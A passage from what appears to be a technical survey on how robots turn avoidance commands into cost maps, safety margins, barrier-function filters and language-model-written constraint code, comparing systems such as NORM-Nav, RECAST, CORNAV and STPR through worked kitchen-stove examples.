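|---|---|---|
| Moving the gripper | 85% and 90% (simulation) | 9 of 10 (real arm) |
| Pushing a block | no test | 45% and 55% (simulation) |

Pushing is harder than moving through the air because the arm has to predict where the block will slide. Pushing a block with no obstacle to avoid succeeded in 80 and 75 per cent of trials, so avoidance doesn't explain all the failures. Going around an obstacle also takes pushes in several directions, which would be difficult even with an exact distance. The one test of moving the gripper without a stated distance went well, though it used different objects and only ten trials. These results suggest that pushing is a bigger problem than the missing distance, but only a test of pushing with a stated distance could confirm this.

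### Cost layers for mobile robots

By 2026, researchers were building similar maps for robots that drive or walk. In *NORM-Nav*, a language model turns each instruction into four fields: the object, the side on which to pass it, the speed, and whether the robot may cross it. It merges long-term rules and momentary instructions into one list. No field specifies a distance, so "keep well away from the grass" and "don't drive on the grass" would presumably produce the same entry.

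The software then fills four layers. The first holds what the laser scanner detects, with a cost of 255 for an obstacle and 100 for open ground. The second marks which objects the robot may or may not cross, the third holds the preferred side, and the fourth limits speed without affecting the route. When the software merges the first two, it gives 255 to any cell of a forbidden object and 100 to any cell of a permitted one. The permitted cell gets 100 even if the scanner reports an obstacle there, which lets the robot drive through a curtain. An order to avoid the grass therefore involves little trade-off, even though it is part of a cost map, because the grass gets the same cost as a wall.

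The forbidden area is the object's bounding box, the smallest rectangle along the map's axes that contains everything the sensors have seen of the object. The software adds a margin only if the instruction also names a side to pass on, and the paper gives no value for it. Otherwise, the robot's clearance depends on the box and the planner's ordinary settings. How far the box extends past the object depends on the map's orientation. The box around a stove 0.6 m wide and 0.6 m deep ends at the oven door if the map's axes run parallel to the kitchen wall, but one corner sticks out 0.3 m into the aisle if the axes lie at 45 degrees to the wall.

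When the instruction names a side, the distance also depends on an exponent that sets how sharply the cost rises from the preferred side to the other. Small exponents kept the robot further from obstacles, while large ones made it follow the side instruction more strictly. The researchers chose 3, mainly so that the robot would keep to the correct side.

In the region-avoidance task, *NORM-Nav* reached the goal and obeyed every instruction in 90 per cent of trials, compared with 60 and 40 per cent for two earlier systems. The researchers also used the Fréchet distance to compare each path with one that a person had driven by remote control. This distance is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other without either turning back. It was 2.16 for *NORM-Nav* and 2.82 and 5.10 for the others.

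Comparing a robot's path with human paths gets closer to what people want than a success rate does, and few systems have been compared this way. But these figures are probably in metres, in which case 2.16 m would be larger than any of the distances at which people stopped an approaching robot. Two paths can differ by that much because one turns a corner early, so the measure can't distinguish a robot that keeps 0.5 m from the grass from one that keeps 1 m. The person with the remote control was also choosing a whole route, which is a different task from showing how much distance "avoid" calls for.

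The wording of a command has more influence in *RECAST* (Cho, Park and colleagues, 2026), a system for a four-legged robot. A vision-language model scores each type of ground and each obstacle from 0 to 1, where 1 means easy to cross. The software then lowers the map's values around each obstacle, most at the obstacle's foot and smoothly less with distance. The model's score determines how far the values drop, but the researchers chose the radius $R$ of the affected area, which is 0.25 m in simulation and 0.4 m on the real robot.

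The final map is a product,

$$M \propto M^T\,(1 - M^C)\,M^H\,M^P,$$

where $M^T$ is the score of the ground, $M^C$ the holes around obstacles, $M^H$ the preferred heading and $M^P$ a bonus of up to 30 per cent for gaps that the model considers passable. In the kitchen, the model might judge the aisle between stove and counter to be passable, and the bonus would then offset part of the penalty for the stove. It could not offset a score of zero.

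In one outdoor scene, the robot's basic instruction was to stay on the paved sidewalk, and it walked straight past a construction fence. With the instruction "stay far from the construction fence, step onto gravel if needed", the avoided area around the fence grew wider and the robot turned onto the gravel. This is a rare case of a phrase for distance changing the size of an avoided area. It is a single example, though, and the permission to use the gravel could have changed the route by itself.

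The paper doesn't specify whether the radius grew or only the depth. A deeper hole is also wider at any given height. If $R$ is the standard deviation of the curve and the other layers have their best values, a hole of depth 0.9 pushes the map below 0.15 up to 14 cm from the object, and a hole of depth 1 does so up to 23 cm. The extra distance for "stay far from" may therefore come from a judgment of how bad it is to touch the fence. That seems a reasonable way to interpret the phrase, but it can't produce 2 m of clearance unless somebody also increases $R$.

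The software uses this map to score ten paths proposed by a neural network, rather than searching it for the best path as planners usually do. It rejects any path whose lowest-scoring part falls below a threshold, and if it rejects all ten, the robot stops. In a night scene with a person blocking the sidewalk, the robot crossed the grass when told to "step onto the grass if the sidewalk is blocked". When told "never step onto the bumpy grass", it stood still because every path crossed either the grass or the hole around the person.

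On the real robot, Cho and colleagues report success in 27 of 35 runs and collisions in 10, while the best earlier system succeeded in 16 and collided in 15. The success rate measures whether the robot came within 1.5 m of its goal, not whether it kept the distance the instruction asked for. In simulation, adding the layer with holes around obstacles raised success from 58.8 to 69.4 per cent but barely changed collisions, which fell from 35.3 to 34.1 per cent. Adding the layer for the preferred heading then cut collisions to 22.4 per cent. Apparently, setting off in a good direction prevented more collisions than penalizing closeness to obstacles did.

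### Should a prohibition have a price?

Soft costs suit vague commands because a stove zone that is too wide causes only a few unnecessary detours, whereas a hard constraint could block the aisle. They also help when the robot is already in the wrong place, which is when people are most likely to tell it to go away. If the robot starts inside a forbidden region, a planner that rejects every path through that region cannot get it out. *Don't Do That!* rules this case out by assuming that the robot starts outside the region. With a soft cost, the robot can drive out, and each metre it travels inside the zone adds to the route's cost.

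Some contact is harmless. In *CaSCo* (2026), a language model or vision-language model estimates how risky it would be to touch each object. The planner then looks for the path with the least total risk, so the robot goes around objects that are risky to touch but may brush past others. A curtain can get a much lower risk estimate than a pan of hot oil, and nobody has to decide for each object whether to forbid contact.

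The main objection to soft costs is that they can't rule out a route. If every route passes the stove, the planner returns the one with the lowest total cost, however high the penalty. *Don't Do That!* criticizes VoxPoser on these grounds, noting that a cost map can't report that no acceptable path exists unless someone sets a limit by hand. Some risks also shouldn't be traded against the length of a detour. A long detour is a good reason to pass close to a cook who finds the robot annoying, but not to pass close to a hot oven door, which is just as hot however long the detour is. And a cook who sees the robot beside the stove can't tell whether it misunderstood the command or decided that the detour was too long.

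Limiting the total cost of a route would be a poor remedy. In the example with $c = 3$, the route past the stove costs 7 and the harmless 10 m detour costs 10, so any limit that blocks the stove route also blocks the detour. The limit has to apply to individual cells or short stretches of a path. A lethal cost, which the search treats as a wall, does this for cells, and the veto in RECAST does something similar for the worst part of each path. Both let the planner reject a route while keeping graded costs on the rest of the map.

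Ali Pour, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CORNAV*, tested the combination on an office floor and a construction site, using maps and sensor data recorded by a four-legged robot. A building schedule lists which rooms are off limits and when, and the architect's drawings give their outlines, so the software doesn't need to estimate a distance. It treats hard zones as obstacles. In soft zones it multiplies the cost of each cell by 5, which adds 4 per metre on floor away from walls. In the kitchen, this robot would take the 6 m detour but not the 10 m one, because the direct route would cost 8.

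The planner reported 15 of 89 requests as impossible. None of the other 74 paths entered a hard zone, as expected from a search that can't cross occupied cells. In 6 of the 15 refusals the goal lay inside a hard zone, and in the other 9 the start did, so a robot that is already in the wrong place is a practical problem.

Whether the planner avoided a soft zone depended heavily on the building's layout. On one floor of the construction site, it went around the soft zones in 78.9 per cent of the trials in which one was active. On the other two floors and in the office, it crossed one in every such trial because there was no way around. In 12 of the 21 office requests, the soft zone covered the only corridor between start and goal. The penalty was the same everywhere, so someone who watched only the office robot might conclude that it had ignored its instructions.

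If a planner uses both kinds of zone, somebody has to decide which kind each command creates. Ali Pour and colleagues start with the label in the schedule and have a language model check the soft zones against safety rules. In four test cases, they deliberately labelled a dangerous area as soft but included notes that described the danger correctly. Without the check, the robot's path entered the area every time. With it, the model changed all four zones to hard and left four harmless ones soft. Eight cases are few, and a cook who says "stay away from the stove" doesn't supply such notes. A command's wording can help, as "never" and "if the sidewalk is blocked" did on the night-time pavement, but "stay away" alone could mean either kind of zone.

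The decision can also depend on who sets the priorities. In a simulation in *Feasibility Analysis and Constraint Selection in Optimization-Based Controllers* (2025), avoiding certain zones is a soft constraint and arriving on time is a hard one, so the robot may cut through a zone to avoid being late. That could be right for a delivery, but in a kitchen most people would want avoidance to come first, at least while the stove is on. The warehouse system of Chae and colleagues allows both approaches, with some zones closed and others that the robot can enter at a penalty.

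A lethal cost or a veto also puts an exact boundary back into a graded map. Suppose the stove's penalty fades as $e^{-y/0.3}$, with $y$ in metres. If the planner treats every cell with more than half the maximum penalty as a wall, the forbidden strip is 21 cm wide. If the threshold is a tenth of the maximum, the strip is 69 cm wide. Cho and colleagues set their veto at 0.35 in simulation and 0.15 on the real robot, and the wording of an instruction doesn't change that threshold.

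## Safety margins: distance as a boundary

A hard margin replaces the trade-off with a yes-or-no test. Let $s(x)$ be the signed distance from the robot's position $x$ to the object, and let $m$ be the margin. The robot may not be at $x$ if

$$s(x) - m \le 0.$$

With a margin of 0.5 m, the robot may move freely 0.51 m from the stove but may never be 0.49 m from it, however long the detour. If the margin blocks the aisle, the robot stays on its side of the kitchen, even when the dining-room door is shut.

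### Stopping before the line

A safety filter checks the controller's commands before they reach the motors. If a command would take the robot across the safety boundary, the filter substitutes a safe one, usually close to the original. The filter doesn't depend on how the controller works, so it can also check commands from a neural network or a person with a joystick.

A moving robot takes time to stop, so a filter has to check where the robot is heading as well as where it is. At 1.5 m/s, a robot that brakes at 3 m/s² travels another $1.5^2/(2 \times 3) = 0.375$ m before stopping. There are three common ways to look ahead.

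Predictive control simulates many sequences of commands over the next few moments. For each sequence it records the smallest value that $s - m$ reaches, and it requires at least one sequence that stays outside the region throughout:

$$\max_{u}\ \min_{k}\ \big[s(x_k) - m\big] > 0,$$

where $u$ is a sequence of commands and $x_k$ the position after $k$ steps. The method copes with almost any rule a program can compute, but it can't see beyond the last simulated step.

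A control barrier function skips the simulation. It treats $h = s - m$ as the distance the robot has left and limits how fast that distance may shrink:

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h.$$

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) sets $\alpha$ to 0.25 per second. The robot may approach the line at up to 0.25 m/s when it is 1 m away, but only 0.05 m/s when it is 0.2 m away. If it starts 1 m away and always moves at the limit, it covers 92 cm in the first ten seconds and never crosses the line. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the robot slow down earlier.

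Reachability analysis works out the answer for every combination of position, heading and speed. It computes a value $V(x)$, the smallest $s - m$ the robot will ever reach if it does its best to keep away while disturbances such as slipping wheels push it the wrong way. The filter requires

$$V(x) > 0.$$

The states that fail this test include the keep-out region and a fringe around it where it is already too late to brake or turn. The fringe is wide when the robot is driving fast towards the stove and disappears when it is driving away. The drawback is the amount of computation, since $V$ has to be recomputed for each new region.

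All three methods take $m$ as given.

### A form with a field for the distance

Feng and colleagues use predictive control. Their language model, GPT-4o, writes the margin into the buffer field of a form, which covers three classes of instruction. Spatial exclusion keeps the robot out of an area, as in "do not go beneath tables" or "keep 0.25 m away from cars". Kinematic modulation limits its speed, as in "slow down on the carpet". Abstract intent covers vaguer requests, such as "be quiet around the bed", which the model has to turn into a distance, a speed limit or both.

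The software then uses two programs to outline the object in the camera image. One recognizes almost any word but draws coarse outlines, while the other draws sharp outlines but doesn't label them correctly. The software keeps the sharp outlines that overlap enough with the coarse ones, projects them onto the floor and computes signed distances from the projected outlines.

At every control step, the filter tries 50 command sequences and refines the best one twice. In one version, it lets the controller's command through if the predicted score stays above 0.25 m, the radius of the robot's base, and otherwise switches to the safest sequence it has found. A second version picks the acceptable command closest to the controller's command, which gives smoother speed changes but takes 10 ms per step instead of 2 ms.

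Feng and colleagues tested the system in simulated homes and gardens, with perfect knowledge of the robot's position, five trials per instruction and a limit of 35 seconds. For areas such as rugs or a swimming pool, the robot respected the instruction in every trial, compared with 25 per cent for a filter that only prevented collisions. The other results were:

| Type of instruction | Respected it | Respected it and reached the goal | Same, with the collision-only filter |
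|---|---|---|---|
| Don't go beneath something | 100% | 92% | 52% |
| Keep a distance | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Slow down near or on something | 93% | 90% | 10% |
| Two instructions at once | 93% | 73% | 20% |
| Be careful | 100% | 60% | 0% |

The robot rarely broke an instruction. When it failed, it usually did so by not reaching its destination, because the software had drawn the forbidden area too large or the filter kept overriding the controller even though a path existed.

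A third system in the comparison shows that oversized forbidden regions can keep a robot from reaching its goal. It identified areas to avoid with an object detector that draws rectangles instead of outlines. In simulated tests with rugs, pools and similar areas, its forbidden regions were so large that 45 per cent of trials ran out of time, against 5 per cent for Feng and colleagues' own system. In an office, a real robot received the instruction "Don't go under the standing desk". With the collision-only filter, it took a short cut under the desk. With the rectangles, it never reached its goal, and with the outlines, it went around the desk and reached it. The real-world test covered only one desk in one office, but its results match the simulation.

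The distance-keeping row of the table combines two instructions. "Maintain 0.25 m margin from cars" specifies a distance, so anyone can check whether the robot obeyed. "Stay away from chairs" doesn't, so the robot can only be checked against a distance that the language model or the researchers supplied. A perfect score is good evidence that the filter enforces that distance, but it can't show that a person would have chosen it. The test of the language model has the same limitation. The model produced a correct form in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other 8, but for a vague instruction, "correct" can only mean that the researchers found the number reasonable.

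### Far enough or slow enough

"Be careful near the stove" doesn't forbid the robot from going there. Feng and colleagues combine a distance and a speed limit by taking the larger of two terms, which in simplified form is

$$\max\big(s(x) - m,\ v_{\max} - v\big) > 0,$$

where $v$ is the robot's speed and $v_{\max}$ the limit. The larger term is positive if either of them is, so the robot has to be far enough away or slow enough. With a margin of 0.5 m and a limit of 0.2 m/s, it may pass the stove at any speed from 0.8 m away. At 0.3 m it may pass at 0.15 m/s but not at 0.3 m/s. This rule never closes the kitchen aisle, however wide the margin.

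The paper's formula instead subtracts the buffer after taking the larger term. Taken literally, it would subtract 0.5 m from a speed. Even a stationary robot near the stove would then score $0.2 - 0.5 = -0.3$, so "be careful" would forbid the same positions as "stay away". Presumably the code applies the buffer only to the distance.

Slowing down makes sense if the worry is noise or a hard bump, but not when the danger grows with time spent nearby. One of the test instructions is "Fruits can fall from the trees". A robot needs 3 seconds to cross under a 3 m canopy at 1 m/s and 15 seconds at 0.2 m/s, so the slow robot is five times as likely to be hit. Similarly, a robot that creeps past a hot oven door absorbs more heat. Whether a robot can slow down instead of keeping its distance depends on the speaker's purpose, which the formula does not account for unless the language model chooses a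 plain exclusion instead.

### Regions that take their size from the object

The rectangles in that comparison come from the system in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024). A person can tell the robot while it drives, "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". The detector draws a rectangle around the matching part of the camera image, the software projects it onto the floor, and a reachability filter treats the projected area as forbidden. To save time, the software starts each new calculation of $V$ from the previous result.

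There is no distance to choose in this system, but the wording of a command still changes the size of the region. In a simulated home gym, "avoid the floormat and weights" produced a region 0.83 times the true area, while "avoid the exercise station" produced one 4.04 times the true area because the detector applied the vaguer phrase to most of the room. Four ways of referring to a hallway rug all gave areas close to the true one. A cook who says "the cooking area" instead of "the stove" could therefore make the robot avoid much of the kitchen, even if they mean only the stove.

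*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the keep-out region a direction as well as a size. A robot arm carrying a full cup may pass beside a laptop but not above it, while an arm carrying a dry sponge may do both. A language model selects the unsafe relations for each pair of held object and nearby object from a list of 12, such as "above", "under" and "around". The software then fits a smooth, rounded block to the scanned points of the laptop. For "above", it adds a copy of those points at a height beyond the arm's reach before fitting the block, which produces a column over the laptop.

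The laptop determines the column's width, so nobody has to estimate a distance. But the spatial test uses only the position of the arm's end. Unless the fitted block allows for the cup, a cup 8 cm wide can extend 4 cm over the keyboard before the filter reacts.

The language model found 99 per cent of more than 50 reference constraints, but only 60 per cent of the constraints it produced were in the reference set, so it tends to forbid too much. In the main experiment, people used a joystick-like interface to steer the arm past a laptop and some books while it held a cup of water. With a filter that only prevented collisions, the arm violated some constraint 42 per cent of the time. With the full filter it never did, though this result covers only the regions the software had drawn. The extra constraints didn't slow people down in a small data-collection study, where they completed 132 transports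 an hour with the filter and 120 without it.

Ravichandran and colleagues use a vision-language model to determine what the robot should avoid, without an instruction for each object. If the model classifies an object's surroundings as dangerous, as with a wet-floor sign, the software widens the object's outline in the image with a 50-pixel brush, which adds about 25 pixels on each side. At a distance of $z$ metres and a focal length of $f$ pixels, 25 pixels span $25z/f$ metres sideways. The software uses measurements from 3 to 7 m away, so the margin is between 14 and 32 cm with the real robot's camera ($f = 552$) and between 27 and 64 cm with the simulated one ($f = 275$). The same sign therefore gets a wider margin when the robot sees it from farther away, and switching to a camera with a different focal length changes every margin even if the settings stay the same. This makes the margin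 hard to justify as a definition of "around", though the variation may matter little for a rough warning zone.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Risk into Distance Fields and CBFs*, use a fixed table of margins. In simulation, they add 0.15 m around high-risk objects, 0.05 m around medium-risk ones and nothing around the rest. They sorted the simulated objects by size, so a harmless sofa could count as high-risk. Around high-risk objects, the wider margin reduced collisions from 14.6 to 11.6 per cent of trials, but it also reduced the average share of the route the robot completed from 67 to 53 per cent. On a real robot steered by a person, the safety filter was more cautious around a dog than around a basketball. The smallest clearance averaged 0.41 m for the dog and 0.14 m for the basketball.

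| System | What sets the size of the region |
|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | a number from the instruction, or the language model's estimate |
| Santos and colleagues | the detector's rectangle, with no added distance |
| Brunke and colleagues | the object's scanned shape, stretched in the forbidden direction |
| Ravichandran and colleagues | a fixed number of pixels around the outline |
| Zhang and colleagues | a preset distance for each risk class |

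Given the command "stay well away from the stove", only the first of these would move the boundary further out, and only if the language model writes a larger number.

### When the robot is already inside

Safety filters work poorly when a command arrives after the robot is already too close, because they generally guarantee only that a robot that starts outside the forbidden region stays outside. Brunke and colleagues state this condition. Ravichandran and colleagues exclude the case by assuming that an update never puts the robot's current position in the forbidden region.

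The barrier inequality still requires the robot to move outwards when it is inside the region, because $h$ is negative there and $-\alpha h$ is positive. With $\alpha = 0.25$ per second and the robot 0.4 m inside the line, it has to move outwards at 0.1 m/s or more. But the required speed falls as the robot nears the line, so a robot that does only the minimum is still 5 cm inside after eight seconds and never fully gets out. The outward requirement also depends on the form of the rule. In one demonstration, Brunke and colleagues replace $\alpha h$ with $h^2$, which works outside the region. Inside, the same formula would let the arm go deeper, because $h^2$ is positive on both sides of the line.

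Feng and colleagues' score has a different weakness. It takes the worst moment of each simulated sequence, including the current position. If the robot is already 0.4 m inside the boundary, no sequence can score better than −0.4, so driving straight out scores the same as staying put. The tests issued every instruction at the start of the run, so they don't show what the robot would do in this case. Scoring the end of each sequence whenever the robot starts inside would be a simple fix.

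Santos and colleagues tested late commands. Their simulated robot drove towards the gym mat and received the command "Avoid the floor mat and weights" after 6, 9 or 12 seconds. When the command came at 9 seconds, a planner that included the new zone but had no safety filter slowed the robot down but couldn't turn it in time, while the robot with the filter got around the mat. At 12 seconds, even the filter couldn't keep the robot completely off the mat, partly because updating $V$ took about 3 seconds. The filter then selected the commands that would take the robot out as fast as possible, which is what most people would want. The test covered only one scene and three timings.

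Moving directly away from the stove can also be the wrong choice. Suppose the margin is 0.8 m to the robot's edge and the robot is in the aisle, in front of the stove, when the cook speaks. The distance to the stove increases towards the counter, so a filter that only increases $s$ pushes the robot there, where it is at most 0.7 m away and still too close. Moving sideways along the front of the stove doesn't change the distance at first, so the robot stays pinned against the counter, probably in the cook's way. Ravichandran and colleagues instead measure the distance to the nearest permitted floor, which would direct the robot towards one end of the aisle.

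### Goals, long objects and moving people

If the goal lies inside the forbidden region, a filter can only hold the robot back. In one of Ravichandran and colleagues' simulations, the controller steered towards an area behind a row of traffic cones, and the robot correctly stopped at the boundary. In the kitchen, the cook might say "stay away from the stove" and later ask the robot to clean up a spill in front of the oven. The barrier rule then makes the robot approach the boundary more and more slowly. This would look like a fault to the cook, because a filter that only adjusts speeds cannot report that two instructions conflict.

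The point from which a robot measures distance matters when it holds a long object. If a gripper holds a 0.6 m broom handle by the middle and keeps 0.25 m from the stove, the end of the handle can still reach 5 cm into it. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, avoid this by measuring from the whole arm and anything it holds, with a preset minimum distance. They trained a neural network to act as a reachability filter for instructions such as "avoid the milk box". The filter can still make mistakes, so measuring from the right points doesn't prevent every collision. In a task that involved placing a block, it reduced collisions with the named objects from 76 to 46 per cent of trials. Success fell from 100 per cent to 60 when the network received exact positions, and to 40 when it had only camera images.

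Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether vision-language models could replace measured distances by judging from pictures if the robot had disturbed a forbidden object. The most accurate of eleven models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognized only 56 per cent of the violations, so the team trained the filter on measured distances.

Moving objects make a safety margin harder to keep because the distance can shrink even while the robot stands still. Feng and colleagues assume a static environment, and Brunke and colleagues tested scenes in which only the arm moved things. The command "keep away from people" breaks that assumption because people move. If a cook walks towards a robot at 1 m/s and the robot can retreat at only 0.3 m/s, the cook closes a margin of 0.8 m in 1.1 seconds. No filter can guarantee the margin in that case, but the robot can at least avoid making things worse.

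A robot can leave extra room before anyone moves. *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) keeps the boundary fixed and changes $\alpha$. A vision-language model rates from 0 to 1 how strongly the robot should yield to what the camera sees, and a higher rating lowers $\alpha$. In simulation, the robot left 0.405 m more room around a standing person than around a harmless object in the same place. When a person walked across its path, the robot avoided collisions at speeds from 0.7 to 0.85 m/s, where the same controller without the ratings collided.

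As with clearances under soft costs, the 0.405 m distance resulted from the ratings, the speed and the geometry of the route rather than from anyone's choice. The ratings are also debatable, since a hospital bed received a higher one (0.553) than a single person (0.513).

### One margin for two purposes

Engineers add safety margins because sensors are inaccurate and robots need room to brake. A speaker who says "stay away" is asking for more distance on top of that margin. Because both distances are in metres, designers may mistakenly store them as one number.

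Suppose the cook would accept a robot staying 0.3 m from the stove. The robot's position estimate can be off by 5 cm, and the robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 0.5 m/s². If the robot is driving straight at the stove, a simple filter starts braking when the robot's edge reaches the line.

| Speed | Room needed for error and braking | Closest approach if 0.3 m serves for both | Margin if the program adds the two | Strip left in the 1.2 m aisle |
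|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 m/s | 0.10 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m | 0.30 m |
| 0.3 m/s | 0.20 m | 0.10 m | 0.50 m | 0.20 m |
| 0.6 m/s | 0.53 m | hits the stove | 0.83 m | none |

A single figure doesn't give the cook 0.3 m at any of these speeds. Adding the two figures fixes that but closes the aisle to the fastest robot unnecessarily, because a robot driving along the aisle isn't heading for the stove and needs no braking distance towards it. With 0.3 m for the cook and 5 cm for the position error, it would have a strip 0.35 m wide.

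The better solution is to have the filter calculate the braking distance from the robot's speed and direction, as Santos and colleagues' design does. The zone contains only what the person named, $V$ accounts for braking, turning and disturbances of up to 0.1 m/s in each direction, and a small extra offset covers delays. Chen and Chandra instead add the robot's radius, the object's radius and an optional padding into one distance, which is harmless as long as the padding serves only one purpose.

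In Feng and colleagues' tests, the instruction about cars sets a distance of 0.25 m, and the robot's radius is also 0.25 m. The version of the filter with the 0.25 m threshold adds the two, so the robot's centre stays 0.5 m from the car and its edge stays 0.25 m away. If a programmer mistook one number for a duplicate and removed it, the centre could come as close as 0.25 m, where the robot's edge would touch the car.

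Storing the margin separately from the allowance for error and braking also matters when the speaker lets the robot come closer. Suppose the cook says "you can go a bit closer" and the program lowers the margin from 0.3 to 0.1 m. At 0.3 m/s, the robot needs 0.2 m for error and braking. If the program stores only the margin, the robot can run into the oven door. If the program also stores the 0.2 m allowance, the robot starts braking 0.3 m from the door and stops 0.1 m short of it.

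## Constraint code written by a language model

A single margin always produces the same kind of region, a band of even width around an object. Some avoidance commands call for a different region, such as everything a camera can see, or an aisle that is closed only while someone is cooking. A language model that writes program code can describe such regions, because code can test conditions and do calculations. For the stove, it might write this function, which returns True if a position is forbidden:

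```python
def forbidden(x, y, door_temp, cook_present):
    if door_temp > 50 and distance_to_stove(x, y) < 0.15:
        return True
    return cook_present and in_aisle(x, y)
```

The code requires the robot to stay at least 15 cm from the oven door while the door is hotter than 50 °C, and out of the aisle while the cook is there. These rules cover both heat and tripping, and they need no end time because they stop applying once the door has cooled and the cook has left. The code could also contain a physical model that uses the door's temperature to calculate how far away a plastic shell must be to stay cool enough. But the command "stay away from the stove" gives neither the temperature nor the distance, so the language model has to guess these numbers or take them from its prompt.

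### From a sentence to a cloud of points

*Don't Do That!* describes a system called STPR (Safe Trajectory Planning with Restrictions), which turns functions like this into obstacles in five steps.

1. An operator fills in a prompt template. It holds a description of the surroundings, the constraint with its numbers, and the first line of a Python function that takes a position and returns True or False.
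2. A language model writes the rest of the function, and also a box large enough to enclose the forbidden region.
3. A program picks random points in the box and keeps those for which the function returns True.
4. The program adds these points to the ones that represent walls and furniture.
5. An ordinary search algorithm looks for a path that keeps clear of all the points. The researchers tried both A* and RRT*, which grows a tree of randomly chosen positions.

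The language model has no part in the search, so it can't drop the constraint halfway along a route. However, the function's only inputs are the three coordinates of a position. The kitchen function above wouldn't fit the template, because it also depends on the door's temperature and whether the cook is there.

Some of the clearance comes from settings outside the function. The A* planner rejects any position less than 0.3 m from a point, so the robot's centre stays about 0.8 m from the middle of a hole with a 0.5 m radius.

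The number of points also matters. The researchers normally used 1,000 for each region. In a disc with a radius of 6 m, 100 points leave more than a square metre of floor for each point, and a robot that needs only 0.3 m of clearance can pass between them. With 10,000 points the gaps are much smaller, but a complete run took 19 to 26 seconds instead of 12 to 18.

### Ten runs in each of four scenarios

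The tests of STPR used a simulated wheeled robot in a house, with ten runs per scenario. The robot had to stay out of a security camera's view, avoid a hidden hole, respond to a report of a raccoon in the kitchen, and keep a safe distance from a fireplace. In the camera and raccoon scenarios, the correct answer was to report that no permissible route existed.

| Scenario | Search without the constraint | Vision-language model draws the route | STPR, 1,000 points | STPR with A*, 100 points |
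|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0% | at most 10% | 100% | 0% |
| Hole | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Raccoon | 0% | 0% and 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Fireplace | 0% | 0% and 10% | 100% | 0% |

The search without the constraint never received the instruction, so its scores of zero only confirm that the usual route would have violated the instruction. The vision-language models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, are a fairer comparison. They received an annotated plan of the house and proposed a route directly, sometimes through walls. Both are far weaker than current models, which might do better.

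Each of the other language models tried in STPR wrote a working function either every time or never. The ten runs with one prompt are therefore weaker evidence than ten separate tests would be, and closer to one test repeated ten times.

The success rates are also weak evidence of whether a region has the right size or shape. In the camera and raccoon scenarios, a region passes if it is big enough to block the way. The raccoon prompt contains no instruction to avoid the kitchen, so the researchers count it as a test of whether the model can infer a ban. But the prompt gives coordinates only for the kitchen entrance, so the model has little else to block.

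The printed function blocks a rectangle 0.8 m by 0.1 m in the doorway but does not apply the 90-degree rotation that the prompt gives for the entrance. If that rotation applies to the rectangle, the function blocks only 0.1 m of the doorway's width and leaves a gap of 0.35 m on each side. The robot still can't get in, because it needs 0.3 m of clearance from both the rectangle and the door frame. A function with its region turned the wrong way would therefore also score 100 per cent. The function also doesn't check whether the raccoon is present, so the ban would continue after the animal had left.

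The researchers also compared STPR with a modified version of VoxPoser, in which a language model writes a cost map. The modified VoxPoser avoided the hole but failed to produce a compliant path in the other scenarios. In the raccoon scenario, it marked the animal's body as unsafe but still planned a route into the kitchen. It could not represent the camera's field of view because a field of view is not a visible object.

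This is good evidence that outlines of visible objects aren't enough for some constraints. It is weaker evidence against VoxPoser, because the researchers removed its cost map, its planner and the programs its language model normally writes. The original VoxPoser can set a radius around a vase, so it could presumably set one around a fireplace.

### How far is a safe distance from the fireplace?

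The fireplace scenario is the closest of the four to "stay away from the stove", but its prompt is much more detailed. It gives the fireplace's position, a heat intensity $H_0 = 1000$, a dissipation factor $\alpha = 0.5$, a safe intensity $H_{\text{safe}} = 50$ and a safe distance $d_{\text{safe}} = 0.5$, and it specifies a "hemispherical heat radiation model". The scenario therefore tests whether a language model can turn given numbers into correct code, not what distance the model would choose if it had only the word "avoid".

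Even with these numbers, the distance isn't settled. If the heat decays exponentially, the forbidden radius $r$ follows from

$$1000\,e^{-0.5r} = 50, \qquad r = \frac{\ln 20}{0.5} \approx 6.0 \text{ m}.$$

If the heat instead falls with the square of the distance, and 1000 is its intensity at 1 m, then

$$\frac{1000}{r^2} = 50, \qquad r = \sqrt{20} \approx 4.5 \text{ m}.$$

"Hemispherical" could also mean that 1000 is the fire's total output, which spreads over a hemisphere with area $2\pi r^2$. That reading gives a distance of 1.8 m. Using only the stated safe distance gives 0.5 m.

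An example environment file in the same paper lists the fireplace with an intensity of 5000 instead of 1000 and leaves the other values unchanged. Each formula then gives a different radius:

| Formula | Radius if $H_0 = 1000$ | Radius if $H_0 = 5000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential decay | 6.0 m | 9.2 m |
| Inverse square, from the value at 1 m | 4.5 m | 10.0 m |
| Total output over a hemisphere | 1.8 m | 4.0 m |
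| Safe distance alone | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |

The prompt doesn't specify a decay law, so the language model has to choose one. The researchers describe the result as a hemispherical model that marks hot zones as unsafe, which fits all three heat formulas. Exponential decay is the natural guess because it is the only one of the three that uses a dissipation factor. The sampling results also suggest that the hot zone was much wider than 0.5 m, because a hundred points were enough to close off the hole, which has a 0.5 m radius, but not the fireplace.

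How the code combines its tests matters as much as the formula. Suppose it forbids a position if the heat is above 50 *or* the distance is below 0.5 m. With exponential decay, the robot then has to stay 6 m away. If the code uses *and* instead, the robot only has to stay 0.5 m away. Both versions use every number in the prompt, and both could look like sensible safety rules at a glance.

### Spacecraft requirements that came with numbers

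A similar approach works in trajectory optimization, where a solver looks for the best sequence of manoeuvres that satisfies a list of equations and inequalities. In *Semantic Constraint Synthesis for Adaptive Trajectory Optimization via Large Language Models*, Brosius, Takubo and colleagues (2026) had language models add constraints to a problem in which a spacecraft has to move from 100 m behind another to 100 m ahead of it in about 7.6 hours.

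GPT-4.1-mini reads a mathematical description of the problem and a requirement in English, and writes the requirement as a formula. GPT-5.2 then turns the formula into code and inserts it into the existing program. The solver runs the program and returns either a trajectory or an error.

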